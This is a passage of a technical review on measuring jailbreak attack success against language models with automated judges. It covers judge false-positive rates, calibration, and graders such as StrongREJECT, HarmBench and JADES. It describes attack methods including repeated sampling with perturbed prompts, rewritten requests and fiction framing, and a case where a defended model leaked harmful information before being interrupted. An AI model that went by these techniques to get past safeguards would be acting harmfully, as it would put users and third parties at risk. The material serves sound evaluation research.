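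The StrongREJECT judge had already flagged all of those responses, so they included none of the refusals it recognised. A judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would have flagged both the harmful and the harmless responses, scoring exactly 50%. Accuracy near chance could therefore mean that the judges make the same mistakes as StrongREJECT.

The judges' scores give stronger evidence of a problem. The researchers measured how often a judge scores a random harmful response higher than a random harmless one. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for a judge that guesses. For JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack method. Changing the threshold can't fix a judge whose scores barely separate harmful responses from harmless ones.

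Even so, this is weak evidence about f. Suppose a second judge repeats half of the 99 false flags in the earlier invented set of 10,000 responses and adds none of its own. An audit restricted to the first judge's flags would find that the second judge wrongly flags half of the harmless responses, but its false-positive rate over the whole set would be 0.5%. However, a judge that misses many of the harmful responses in such an audit probably misses many others too, because responses that another judge has already caught are unlikely to be unusually hard to recognise.

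*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reports different results for the same kind of judge on an unfiltered set of 1,040 responses from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Human labellers counted 48 of the responses as successes for the attacker. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 of those (44%) and wrongly flagged 6 harmless responses (a false-positive rate of 0.6%), for an overall accuracy of 97%. The study's eight automated evaluators all agreed on 928 responses, and the other 112 included 39 of the 48 successes. The high accuracy comes mostly from easy refusals, but an ASR depends mostly on the responses that evaluators disagree about.

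Labelling some unflagged responses makes it possible to separate these effects. For *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on a safeguard for models that take audio, people labelled 500 responses from five target models without knowing the judge's verdict. They overturned 43 of the judge's 226 flags, or 19%, which an audit of the flags alone would also have found. Because they also labelled the 274 unflagged responses, their labels also show 91% overall agreement with the judge, a false-positive rate of 14% and a miss rate of just under 2%.

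### Whether a panel of judges helps

Using several judges is an obvious remedy, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested it on its set of flagged responses. Averaging the judges' scores did not produce a clear correlation with the human ratings. The researchers also measured how far the judges agreed, with a score based on the share p of judges that flag a response (p here being a share of judges, unlike the harm probability used elsewhere):

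agreement = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The score is 1 when all the judges agree and 0 when they split evenly. With four judges, a three-to-one verdict scores only 0.19. On several requests, the average score was close to 1 although the judges were mostly wrong.

The researchers also collected 971 responses that at most one of the four judges had labelled correctly. If these come from the same balanced set of 2,746, at least three judges, and therefore a majority vote, were wrong on 35% of the set. Four judges with an average accuracy of 57% and independent errors would produce this result on about 22% of responses. The higher rate is consistent with the shared errors described earlier, and adding more judges of the same kind would do little to correct the labels on these responses.

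Agreement among judges is stronger evidence on ordinary responses. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, at most seven of the 928 unanimous verdicts can be wrong, because the most sensitive evaluator missed so few successes. But nearly all of those verdicts were rejections, and while a panel is good at confirming refusals, a single judge can usually do that alone. When one judge has flagged a response, the other judges provide much less independent evidence about whether the flag is correct than their number suggests.

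### Why two audits disagree about repeated sampling

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected reported ASRs by multiplying them by the judge's precision. In one setting, repeated sampling with small random changes to the prompt had the highest ASR of the attack methods before the correction and the lowest after it. The paper concludes that the judge's false flags inflate this method's ASR more than they inflate the others'. Beyer and colleagues, however, concluded that judge error often affects repeated sampling less than it affects sampling a single response.

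Both audits took their flags from StrongREJECT with the same threshold, so the judge cannot be the reason. They also drew on the same benchmark and shared two target models, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, but their corrections differed. Multiplying by precision treats every success as if it rested on one flag, whereas Beyer and colleagues gave credit for each additional flag. The table shows the chance that at least one of a request's K flags is correct, for two values of precision.

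| Flags on the request (K) | Precision 54%, independent errors | Precision 22%, independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 22% |
| 2 | 79% | 39% |
| 5 | 98% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 92% |

Multiplying the reported ASR by precision applies the top row to every request. This is correct if evaluators stop at the first flag, or if the flags on a request are either all correct or all wrong. It lowers the ASR far too much if errors are independent and a run of thousands of responses has collected ten flags. Even at a precision of 22%, a reported ASR of 90% should fall only to 83% if every success had ten flags with independent errors, but multiplication lowers it to 20%. The correction alone could therefore move an attack method that collects many flags per request from first place to last.

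Precision also differed, from 54% or 59% in one audit to about 22% overall in the other. The scoring rules for people do not obviously account for this difference. Beyer and colleagues followed the StrongREJECT benchmark's guidelines for human labellers, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted partial compliance and useless instructions as harmful, which should have led people to uphold more flags. The choice of target models also suggests that *A Coin Flip for Safety* should have had the higher precision, because it added two larger models whose responses were slightly easier for its judges to classify, while Beyer and colleagues added two models with special defences.

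A better explanation is that the two papers sampled differently. Beyer and colleagues sampled 50 responses to a prompt without changing it further. The method that fell to last place in *A Coin Flip for Safety* changed the prompt at every attempt, for up to 10,000 attempts per request. Distorted responses and the far larger number of attempts both create more opportunities for the judge to make mistakes. Beyer and colleagues did not include this method in their corrected results, so we can infer little about it from their finding that false flags hardly matter at N = 50.

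How much either correction should remove depends on whether false flags cluster by request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* has an average of 66 human labels per request, enough in principle to measure this. It uses them to estimate how likely a set of flagged responses is to contain at least one harmful one. For repeated sampling with random changes, one flag gave very little confidence, so the paper recommends collecting several flagged responses before counting a request as a success. If the judge's errors were independent, 95% confidence that at least one response is harmful would take four flags at a precision of 54% and about twelve at 22%. If the same misleading passage appears in every response, additional flags add no evidence.

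## Measuring a judge's error rates

To work out how many false successes a judge will add, evaluators need its false-positive rate f on the responses they are scoring. A calibration study measures this rate by having people label some of those responses and comparing their labels with the judge's verdicts. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, recommends this check on a representative sample. The guidance does not cover adversarial testing of safeguards, where a representative sample is hardest to get.

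### Designing the study

Evaluators should write down what counts as harmful before anyone labels a response. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) describes a standard that gives each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. The scores that make a response harmful (in most categories, a 2 on either) are listed in a separate document, so the benchmark's maintainers can move the threshold without relabelling responses. The judge and the labellers should work from the same definition. If the judge is instructed to count any relevant information as harmful and the labellers look for usable instructions, part of the measured f comes from the difference between their definitions.

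The responses used to measure a judge's error rates should be drawn at random from the evaluation itself, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judge accuracy varies with the target model, the request and the attack method. Accuracy also varies with the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language-model judges recognise explicit violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

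The sample used to measure a judge's error rates should exclude responses that were used to choose or tune the judge. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises anyone who improves a judge after a poor result to check it again on fresh data. Maple and colleagues compared candidate judges on 859 labelled responses, chose an ensemble of language models, and reported its error rates on the same responses. Reusing the data this way tends to make the chosen judge's error rates look lower than they are.

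Labellers should not know the judge's verdict. The labellers for *SARSteer* also did not know which target model wrote a response or whether a safeguard was active. If labellers see only flagged responses, they know the verdict anyway, so evaluators should mix in some unflagged ones.

Two people should label each response independently and then settle their disagreements. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, did this for 80 responses, after a trial round in which the labellers had to recognise known harmful examples. The labellers agreed on 75. The other five all turned out to be harmful, and in two of them a polite refusal at the start had misled one labeller. In the MLCommons study, nine people labelled the same 40 responses and reached an agreement score of 0.88 on the final verdict, but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the two component scores. One person then labelled each of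 the other 819 responses alone. This saved a lot of work, but agreement on 40 responses is weak evidence that the remaining labels are reliable.

Evaluators should report f with an interval for each target model and attack method. The 859 MLCommons responses came from twelve target models and ten attack methods, or about seven per combination. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition. That number suits comparisons of average scores, Arawjo's main concern, but is much too small for measuring rare false flags. A judge that makes no mistakes on 30 harmless responses could still have an f of 10%.

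### The cost of labelling random responses

The most direct way to estimate f is to label randomly chosen harmless responses and count how many the judge flagged. For a 95% interval that extends a distance d on either side of f, the number of harmless responses needed is

n = 1.96² × f × (1 − f) / d².

Estimating f = 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 labelled responses. At a minute per response, that is 158 hours of work for one labeller, or 317 hours in total if two people label every response.

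| False-positive rate (f) | Margin of error | Harmless responses to label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±2 points | about 860 |
| 1% | ±0.2 points | about 9,500 |
| 0.1% | ±0.02 points | about 96,000 |

The margin is a fifth of f in every row. Labellers must find roughly 90 mistakes to get that precision, so they have to read more responses when mistakes are rarer.

Showing that a judge is accurate enough for large N is even harder. If labellers find no false flags among n harmless responses, the 95% upper confidence limit on f is about 3/n. The earlier limit for N = 1,000 was one mistake in 20,000, so labellers would have to read 60,000 harmless responses without finding a false flag to confirm that a judge meets it.

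Evaluators who also want the judge's sensitivity s have to divide their labels between harmful and harmless responses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, propose a small pilot, with perhaps ten responses of each kind, to find out where further labels would help most. When evaluators use f and s to estimate the true share of harmful responses, the human labels contribute an uncertainty proportional to

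(1 − b)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + b² × s(1 − s)/m₁,

where b is the base rate and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled harmless and harmful responses. When harm is rare, b² is tiny and nearly all the uncertainty comes from f. With b = 1%, f = 1% and s = 90%, the best split is about 33 harmless responses for each harmful one. A pilot of ten would be too small here, though, because a judge with f = 1% makes no mistake on ten harmless responses about nine times in ten.

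### Auditing only the flagged responses

If the judge has already scored every response, estimating f takes much less human labeling. All false flags are among the flagged responses, so people can count them without checking the rest. The denominator, the number of harmless responses, is close to the total number of responses when harm is rare.

The invented evaluation of 100 requests had 100,000 responses and 1,500 flags. Suppose that people label 300 of these flags, drawn at random, and overturn 180, or 60%. About 900 of the 1,500 flags are then false and 600 correct, which gives

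f ≈ 900 / 99,400 ≈ 0.9%.

The margin of error on the 60% is about 5.5 points, so f lies between roughly 0.8% and 1.0%. The calculation ignores harmful responses that the judge missed, but even if the judge missed as many as it caught, f would still be 0.91%. Getting the same precision from random harmless responses would take about 50,000 labels.

Labelling time grows with the number of separate estimates. Four target models and five attack methods make twenty combinations, so labelling 300 flagged responses for each means labelling 6,000 in total. If two labellers each read every response and spend a minute on it, that takes 200 hours of reading between them.

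The 0.9% holds only for this run, because the share of harmless responses that the judge flags depends on the mix of those responses. With the same judge, f will fall if the next target model writes more one-line refusals and rise if it writes more half-answers that look like compliance. The interval is narrow because it covers only the sampling error from drawing 300 of these 1,500 flags, and leaves out variation between sets of requests. Most of the flags fall on ten requests, and another set of 100 might contain three such requests or twenty.

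Labeling a random sample of flags is also a poor way to check the reported ASR. About 272 of the 300 labels would fall on the ten heavily flagged requests and only about eight on the forty requests with a single flag, where one label decides whether the success stands. With the same 300 labels, people could instead check all 40 single flags, all 100 flags on the twenty requests with five each, and 160 of the 1,360 flags on the ten heavily flagged requests. The evaluators would then have to weight each group by its size when calculating f. The margin of error would grow slightly, from about 0.08 to 0.10 points, but the labels would determine whether sixty of the seventy successes stand.

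When a judge returns a score, evaluators can hand-label more of the responses near the threshold, where a small error in the score changes the verdict. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of requests that combine text with images, used 250 responses from four test conditions, all labelled by one person. It sampled extra responses from just above and below the threshold, then weighted the results to represent the full set. Replacing the judge's labels with human ones would have raised the ASR by 7 points in one condition and lowered it by 3 in another. The main rankings did not change, but the shifts are rough estimates because each condition had only about sixty labels.

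### Clustered errors in the same 100 requests

The judge's errors are unevenly distributed across requests. Although f averages 0.9%, thirty of the 100 requests have no flags in 1,000 responses. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.9% of harmless responses on every request, independently each time, the chance of a request having no flags would be 0.991^1,000, or about 0.01%, and the evaluators would expect flags on all 100 requests.

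The uneven spread of flags does not by itself prove that the judge's errors cluster, because real harm clusters too. But the human audit shows about 900 false flags, far too many to have missed thirty requests by chance. Only 140 flags fall outside the ten heavily flagged requests, so at least 760 of the false flags must be on those ten.

| Requests | Responses | Flags | False-positive rate in the group |
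|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30,000 | 0 | 0 in this run, and probably below 0.01% with further sampling |
| 40 | 40,000 | 40 | at most 0.1% |
| 20 | 20,000 | 100 | at most 0.5% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,360 | about 8% to 9% |

No group has a rate near the average of 0.9%. Evaluators can check whether a single f is a usable summary of any audited run, without further auditing, by comparing the expected and actual numbers of unflagged requests.

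### How much error rates change between sets of responses

Labelling is expensive, so evaluators are tempted to take an error rate from an earlier paper, such as Gao's comparison of four judges. That comparison used 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set, each labelled by majority vote of three people. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, which was trained for this task. The other three were small general language models given a short scoring instruction. The precision and recall Gao reports imply that people labelled 270 responses harmful and 326 harmless.

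| Judge | Sensitivity (s) | False-positive rate (f) | Share of all responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 12.6% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 0.9% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 0.6% | 3% |

The true share of harmful responses was 45%. Gao concludes that the dedicated classifier flags too much, while the prompted judges miss a large and unpredictable part of the harm. The evidence supports the conclusion about the prompted judges well, but the one about the dedicated classifier is based on a single classifier, and Phi-3.5-mini wrongly flagged nearly as many harmless responses. The two Qwen judges have a low f mainly because they flag almost nothing. Their rates are also uncertain, since the 0.9% comes from three false flags and its 95% interval is about 0.3% to 2.7%. Gao did not tune the scoring instruction and tested no large commercial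 model, so the low sensitivities may not apply to the judges that well-funded evaluators use.

Nor does the 16% describe the HarmBench classifier in general. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested it on 100 responses from another public benchmark, half of them harmful. They then had a language model rewrite the responses in different styles without changing the content, and people labelled the new versions. The human labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time. The table adds the earlier result from *What Counts as Attack Success?*

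| Responses judged by a HarmBench classifier | Harmless responses flagged (f) | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|
| 596 from HarmBench's validation set (Gao) | 16% | 3% |
| 100 from another benchmark (Eiras and colleagues) | 22% | 12% |
| The same 100 rewritten as stories (Eiras and colleagues) | 14% | 36% |
| 1,040 from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models (*What Counts as Attack Success?*) | 0.6% | 44% |

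The classifier flags too much and misses almost nothing on the validation set, but does the reverse on the Llama responses. The change of style is the cleanest comparison because the content stayed the same, and the miss rate tripled. The change affected other judges differently. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, missed slightly less harm in the stories than in the originals, but its f rose from 12% to 18%. That rise represents only three extra mistakes, since there were just 50 harmless responses.

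The MLCommons benchmark shows that error rates may not carry over from one set of responses to another, even within one project. On the 859 calibration responses, the ensemble flagged 37.9% of the harmless responses and missed 16.4% of the harmful ones. At those rates, it would flag between 37.9% of a set of responses, if all were harmless, and 83.6%, if all were harmful. Yet in the benchmark it flagged only 18.65% of the responses to altered requests and 11.08% of the responses to plain ones. Its f in the benchmark must have been below 19%, at most half the calibration figure, unless it flagged harmful responses less often than harmless ones. The calibration responses came from only 15 requests and a different panel of target models, and they must have contained more text that is hard to judge.

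Maple and colleagues also found that the human labels seemed to vary more with the target model that wrote the response than with the labeller. They conclude that future calibration sets should cover more target models. This is a reason for an evaluator with a fixed number of labels to spread them over many models and requests rather than taking hundreds from a few.

### Misleading figures in published calibration studies

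A published "false positive rate" may be calculated over all responses rather than only the harmless ones, even when people labelled both flagged and unflagged responses. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) had two safety experts label 270 responses and reports a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6% for the judge. These rates are 10 false positives and 26 false negatives, each divided by all 270 responses. The stated precision of 94.4% implies that about 76 responses were harmless and 194 harmful. The judge therefore flagged about 13% of harmless responses (f), more than three times the published rate, and missed about 13% of harmful ones. SARSteer likewise divides 3 false negatives by all 500 responses, though only 186 were harmful.

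Many papers report only an agreement score such as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Researchers often call a kappa above 0.6 "substantial". The judge in the earlier invented table of 10,000 responses, with s = 90% and f = 1%, has a kappa of 0.62, but at N = 50 it would still wrongly record a success for about 40% of safely handled requests.

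Arawjo gives an example from real data in which a good agreement score hid a false result. Six language models graded 860 student essays on four topics, and their average grades agreed with human grades on a random sample with a kappa of 0.66. A standard test on the models' grades found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human grades for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had graded one topic slightly too generously and another slightly too harshly, which a single agreement score could not show. A judge that is harsher on one target model than on another would distort a safety comparison in the same way.

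### The request and the instructions the judge receives

When an attack alters a request, evaluators must decide which version to show the judge. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 272 studies, tested how much this choice matters. They took saved responses to an attack that rewrites the whole request, in four batches of 97 to 100, and ran the HarmBench judge on each response twice. The judge flagged 83% to 94% of the responses in a batch when shown the altered request, but 3% to 18% when shown the original. The gap within a batch was 71 to 87 percentage points.

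The HarmBench judge decides whether a response is an example of the behaviour described to it, so changing the description changes what it checks for. Given the rewritten request, the judge may count a response as harmful because it does what that request asked, or because the attack's wording looks suspicious. Given the original request, it may miss a harmful answer that follows the form of the rewritten one. Another judge, which read only the response, flagged 27% to 61% of the responses in each batch. Between 25% and 46% of all responses in each batch were flagged by this judge but passed by the HarmBench judge when it was given the original request. Hong and colleagues had no human labels, so they could not determine which verdicts were right.

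The original request is still the better default context for the judge, because an ASR is supposed to measure whether the attacker got help with that request. The MLCommons standard also uses it. In repeated sampling with small random changes to the prompt, using the original request also means that the judge assesses all N responses against the same request. Such changes usually leave the request recognisable, so the choice probably matters less there than in the experiment by Hong and colleagues. Labellers in a calibration study should see the same version as the judge, and their labels will show whether the judge misses answers in unusual forms.

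The wording of the scoring instructions also affects a judge's verdicts. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested twelve versions of the instructions, all based on the same definition of harm, on one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge scored responses from six target models to 400 HarmBench requests. For DeepSeek V3, the share of responses it flagged ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version. Versions that differed only in phrasing gave shares up to 20 points apart. For GPT-4.1, the range was 2 points. Across the six models, the flagged share varied by almost 40 points for copyright requests and not at all for harassment requests.

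No version of the instructions was consistently stricter. Instructions to give one overall verdict generally led to more flags for DeepSeek V3 than instructions to check each claim separately, but to fewer for MiniMax M2, which rarely complied. The overall-verdict versions flagged at most 0.5% of MiniMax M2's responses, and the claim-by-claim versions flagged up to 4.2%. Zhang had no human labels either, so the claim-by-claim versions may have raised false flags, or the overall-verdict versions may have missed harm. If all the flags were false and independent, the false success rate at N = 50 would be 22% with f = 0.5% and 88% with f = 4.2%.

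A measured f therefore applies only to one judge model with one exact set of instructions and one threshold. Changing any of these requires a new estimate, but evaluators can reuse the old human labels if the definition of harm is the same. If the labels are from a random sample of responses, the new judge only has to score that sample. Labels from an audit of flagged responses cover only what the old judge flagged, so people will also have to label a sample of the responses that only the new judge flags.

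## Choosing or writing a stricter grader

Evaluators have little control over how often a target model writes odd or half-useful answers, but they can choose the grader. A loose grader flags any response that isn't a refusal, while a strict one flags only responses that give specific, usable help with the request. The two differ mainly on empty compliance, where the target model agrees to help and then writes something vague, garbled or beside the point.

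Attacks often produce empty compliance. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce an attack with a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4 and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. They then ran 37 attack methods on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so any change in its scores had to come from the quality of its answers. The methods that did most to stop other models from refusing tended to make Dolphin's answers worse.

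### Why strictness pays at large N

With N = 1,000 samples per request, cutting the grader's false positive rate f from 1% to 0.01% lowers the false success rate on safely handled requests from nearly 100% to 9.5%. Stricter instructions usually also make the grader miss more real successes, and how much this affects the measured attack success rate depends on how those misses are distributed.

Suppose 50 of 100 requests never produce harm and the other 50 have p = 1%. A loose grader has s = 95% and f = 1%, while a strict one has s = 60% and f = 0.01%.

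| | ASR@1 | ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.50% | 50.0% |
| Loose grader | 1.47% | over 99.9% |
| Strict grader, misses spread at random | 0.31% | 54.6% |
| Strict grader, misses all harm on 20 of the 50 harmful requests | 0.31% | 36.6% |

A grader that misses harmful responses at random still catches almost all of the 50 requests that can produce harm, but if its misses all fall on the same 20 requests, the measured rate is 13 points too low. The error from a stricter rule therefore depends on whether the rule misses scattered harmful responses or a whole kind of answer.

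### Refusal phrases, classifiers and rubrics

The crudest graders search each response for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and count any response without one as a success. Souly and colleagues compared this method and several others with human scores for 1,361 responses. Each human score was the median of five labellers' ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Grader | Average excess over the human score | Average error | Agreement on the ranking of attacks |
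|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, written rubric | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, trained model | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

The last column is a rank correlation, which is 1 when the grader ranks the attack methods in the same order as people do and −1 when it reverses that order. Phrase matching overstated harm by nearly half the scale and tended to rank the attacks backwards. It can also miss harm when a harmful answer contains a word on the list, such as "illegal".

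The moderation filter shows that a low f is not enough. It gave the lowest average score, 0.019, to responses that people considered completely harmless, but its average error on responses with at least some harm was 0.76, so it missed most of the harm.

The classifier from *HarmBench* (2024) is a version of Llama 2 13B trained to decide whether the target model did what the request asked or clearly tried to, so malicious code that doesn't work still counts as a success. The paper also tested graders on three kinds of unusual text: responses that refuse and then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful answers to some other request. Many classifiers then in use did badly on these.

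StrongREJECT asks the judge three questions. Did the target model refuse (1 for yes, 0 for no)? How specific was the response, and how convincing, each from 1 to 5? After rescaling the two ratings to run from 0 to 1,

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A general language model applies the written rubric. The trained version is Gemma 2B, a much smaller model trained on the rubric's scores. In a 2024 comparison, both agreed with people more closely than any other grader did, though the HarmBench classifier came close.

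That result is weak evidence about f. The written rubric gave completely harmless responses an average score of 0.039, so anywhere from none to 7.8% of them could have reached 0.5. The formula also lets one quality make up for the lack of the other, so a fully convincing answer with no specific content scores exactly 0.5. The prompt that Nguyen and colleagues reproduce tells the judge to "Err on the side of giving higher scores" when it is uncertain between two ratings. With 1,000 responses per request, it makes more sense to have the judge err toward lower scores and to require a minimum specificity rating. Either change would require a new estimate of f.

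### Criteria written for each question

With a general rubric, the judge has to work out what would count as useful help with each request. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) specifies this in advance for 200 requests, listing the things a useful answer must name and the steps it must explain. The lists average 4.3 points, and the score is the share of those points that the judge finds in the response.

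They tested this grader, GuidedEval, on responses that had failed in five recognisable ways. The table gives the share of these failures that each grader counted as successes.

| How the response failed | Refusal phrases | HarmBench classifier | StrongREJECT | GuidedEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to help, then refuses | 8% | 31% | 22% | 6% |
| Gives only general advice | 36% | 13% | 25% | 9% |
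| Rewords the request | 88% | 64% | 17% | 5% |
| Is garbled | 74% | 36% | 11% | 4% |
| Misunderstands the request | 73% | 22% | 39% | 7% |

A language model picked out the failures, and a few of them did contain some harmful information, so a small share of these "false" flags were correct. The differences between graders are still large and depend on the kind of failure. The HarmBench classifier is a poor choice for a target model that tends to repeat the request or produce gibberish, while StrongREJECT is weaker on fluent answers to the wrong question.

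Two human experts agreed with each other on 93% of 700 responses, and with GuidedEval's main judge model on 97% and 95% of them. Huang and colleagues also report that the best attack scored about 30%, although some of the methods had published success rates above 90%. These figures are not comparable because GuidedEval's "ASR" is an average of partial scores, so an attack that always delivered 30% of the listed points would also score 30%.

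The main risk of a fixed list is that an answer may reach the harmful goal by a route the list's writers didn't foresee. Such an answer scores low every time the target model gives it, and a consistent miss like this distorts the measured success rate more than an occasional one.

*JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the criteria instead. The model splits the request into at most five weighted sub-questions. Further steps remove irrelevant sentences from the response, match the rest to the sub-questions and score each answer on a five-level scale. A weighted total above 0.25 counts as a success. Chu and colleagues report 98.5% agreement with people on 400 responses. Mu ran JADES on the same 400 with a different judge model and got 92.3%, or about five times as many disagreements. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues) similarly extracts the relevant evidence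 from a response before judging it.

Mu's September 2026 comparison is the best recent source of error rates for these designs because five of its six graders used the same judge model. The sixth, the HarmBench classifier, doesn't need one. The rates below are for the 330 responses that weren't plain refusals. The StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench rates and JADES's sensitivity follow from the accuracy, precision and F1 scores that Mu reports.

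| Grader | False-positive rate (f) | Sensitivity (s) |
|---|---|---|
| JADES | 3.9% | 92% |
| StrongREJECT, written rubric | 5.8% | 89% |
| JailbreakBench, one overall verdict | 11.7% | 75% |

JADES does better than the single verdict on both measures. Raising a threshold improves one only by worsening the other, so the structured questions must be helping the judge distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones. But JADES's 3.9% comes from only ten false flags, and its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 7%.

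A grader with several stages can still have a high f. The newest large benchmark, from Maple and colleagues in October 2026, detects refusals, decodes disguised text and scores two aspects of harm in separate stages, but its judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of the harmless calibration responses. Its developers tuned the judge to miss few harmful responses, accepting more false flags in return. Its rules are also looser than they first appear. In most categories, treating the harmful behaviour as acceptable is enough for a flag, and complying as though the request were routine can count as doing so. Evaluators who care only about practical help could use the help score alone.

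Cost matters too when there are a million responses to judge. GuidedEval checks all its points in one call to the judge, while JADES needs several steps for each response. Hughes and colleagues found that judging made up 95% of the total cost for the cheaper target models, even with a single-call judge.

### Graded scores and thresholds

A yes-or-no grader's instructions set the cutoff for what counts as harmful, but if a grader scores responses on a scale, evaluators can change the cutoff later without grading the responses again. This helps less if few scores fall in the middle of the scale. Huang and colleagues found that StrongREJECT scores cluster at the two ends, while GuidedEval scores are spread more evenly.

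A higher threshold removes false flags on half-answers. The convincing but empty answer that scores 0.5 on StrongREJECT would stay below a threshold of 0.75 even if the judge rated its specificity one point too high. But a higher threshold also discards answers that give real partial help, and there may be many of these. Chu and colleagues count scores between 0.25 and 0.75 as partial successes. Full successes made up at most a quarter of the total for every attack they tested, so raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 would remove at least three-quarters of the successes.

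Judges also disagree less about the top of a scale. In *ADVERSA* (2026), three judges scored every response, and all three gave 4 or more to each of the responses that counted as successes, though there were only four. Most disagreements were between 1 and 2, over whether a response was a flat refusal or a polite one that acknowledged the topic. With a threshold near the bottom of such a scale, whether a refusal was flagged as a success would depend on the judge's taste.

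Evaluators can choose the threshold to suit N. They can use a calibration sample to measure f, the share of harmless responses that reach the threshold, at each possible setting. The lowest threshold with an acceptable f keeps sensitivity as high as possible. But if one harmless response in 1,000 gets the top score, no threshold will bring f below 0.1%, and evaluators have to change the grader itself.

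### Whether the answer has to be correct

*HarmBench* counts harmful answers as successful attacks even when they are wrong, to separate the strength of a model's safeguards from its skill. A weak model that tries to write malware and fails has still not refused, and a grader that required working code would make the model look well defended.

A grader that measures practical harm should not count wrong answers as successes. StrongREJECT's convincingness rating penalises obvious nonsense, but a confident answer with the wrong quantities may still convince a judge. Chu and colleagues therefore offer an optional step that splits the response into single claims and checks each one. On 200 responses to 50 questions with reference answers from Wikipedia, this raised accuracy by more than ten points, to 97%.

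A judge that checks facts may reject an answer over one mistake that a knowledgeable attacker would notice and correct. The judge also needs to know the right answer, and evaluators may not be able to safely write a reference answer for the most dangerous requests. Souly and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing questions that anyone with Internet access could answer within an hour. The answers are therefore easy to check, but the questions leave out the most dangerous knowledge.

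### Filters for length and repetition

Hughes and colleagues noticed a few patterns in their judge's false flags and added simple filters to catch them. A flagged response ended the sampling only if it had more than 50 words and differed from the original request by more than eight words. They also excluded responses containing certain phrases that the target model used when it commented on the strange form of the input instead of answering it.

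Such filters take little compute and remove restatements, short non-answers and failed attempts at decoding, but their mistakes are systematic. If the complete answer to a request is a name, a single command or one defamatory sentence, the 50-word rule will reject it in every sample. The rule also seems inconsistent with the human review's standard, which accepted even small harmful fragments.

Phrase filters can do more damage by discarding correct flags. In one test of Gray Swan's Cygnet model, 90% of the responses that the judge flagged contained a notice that the defence had interrupted the model. A filter that treated this notice as a refusal would have discarded all of those responses, although Hughes and colleagues found that the model had already given harmful information before the interruption.

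### Fiction, disclaimers and refusals that don't hold

Many rubrics list fiction, role-play and safety warnings as signs that the target model evaded the request. This removes false flags on stories that mention a crime without explaining it. But a story can also contain complete instructions, and small judges often fail to distinguish the two kinds of story.

*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) tested eight judge models with the same rubric, which had separate labels for refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. The judges were instructed to assess the substance of a response rather than its form. The judge Llama 3.1 8B never used the compliance label on 900 responses from Gemma 3 12B, although the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used it 128 times. The two still agreed on 78% of the responses because most were clear refusals.

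Across two sets of 900 responses, the reference judge found compliance in 41 answers to requests framed as fiction. The table shows how many of those answers four other judges also labelled as compliance.

| Judge | Fictional answers labelled as compliance, out of 41 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 37 |

The reference judge probably errs towards strictness. Human labellers counted about 27% and 28% of the two sets as compliance, while the reference judge counted 17% and 15% on the same sample, though the margins of error are wide. Size alone doesn't explain the failures, since gpt-oss-20b found slightly more compliance than a much larger model from the same family. Bin Safi suspects that judges answering with a single word are influenced by a response's style, while those that reason first are not, but the study did not test this directly.

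Llama 3.1 8B would have a very low false-positive rate as a judge in a repeated-sampling evaluation, but it would rate a target model as perfectly safe even if that model answered every request with a detailed story. Bin Safi proposes a free check: count how often each judge uses each label. A judge is suspect if it uses a label at most a third as often as other competent judges do. The check applies only to labels that at least a tenth of the responses receive, so it needs a set with many harmful responses. Evaluators of a well-defended model would have to run it on a different set.

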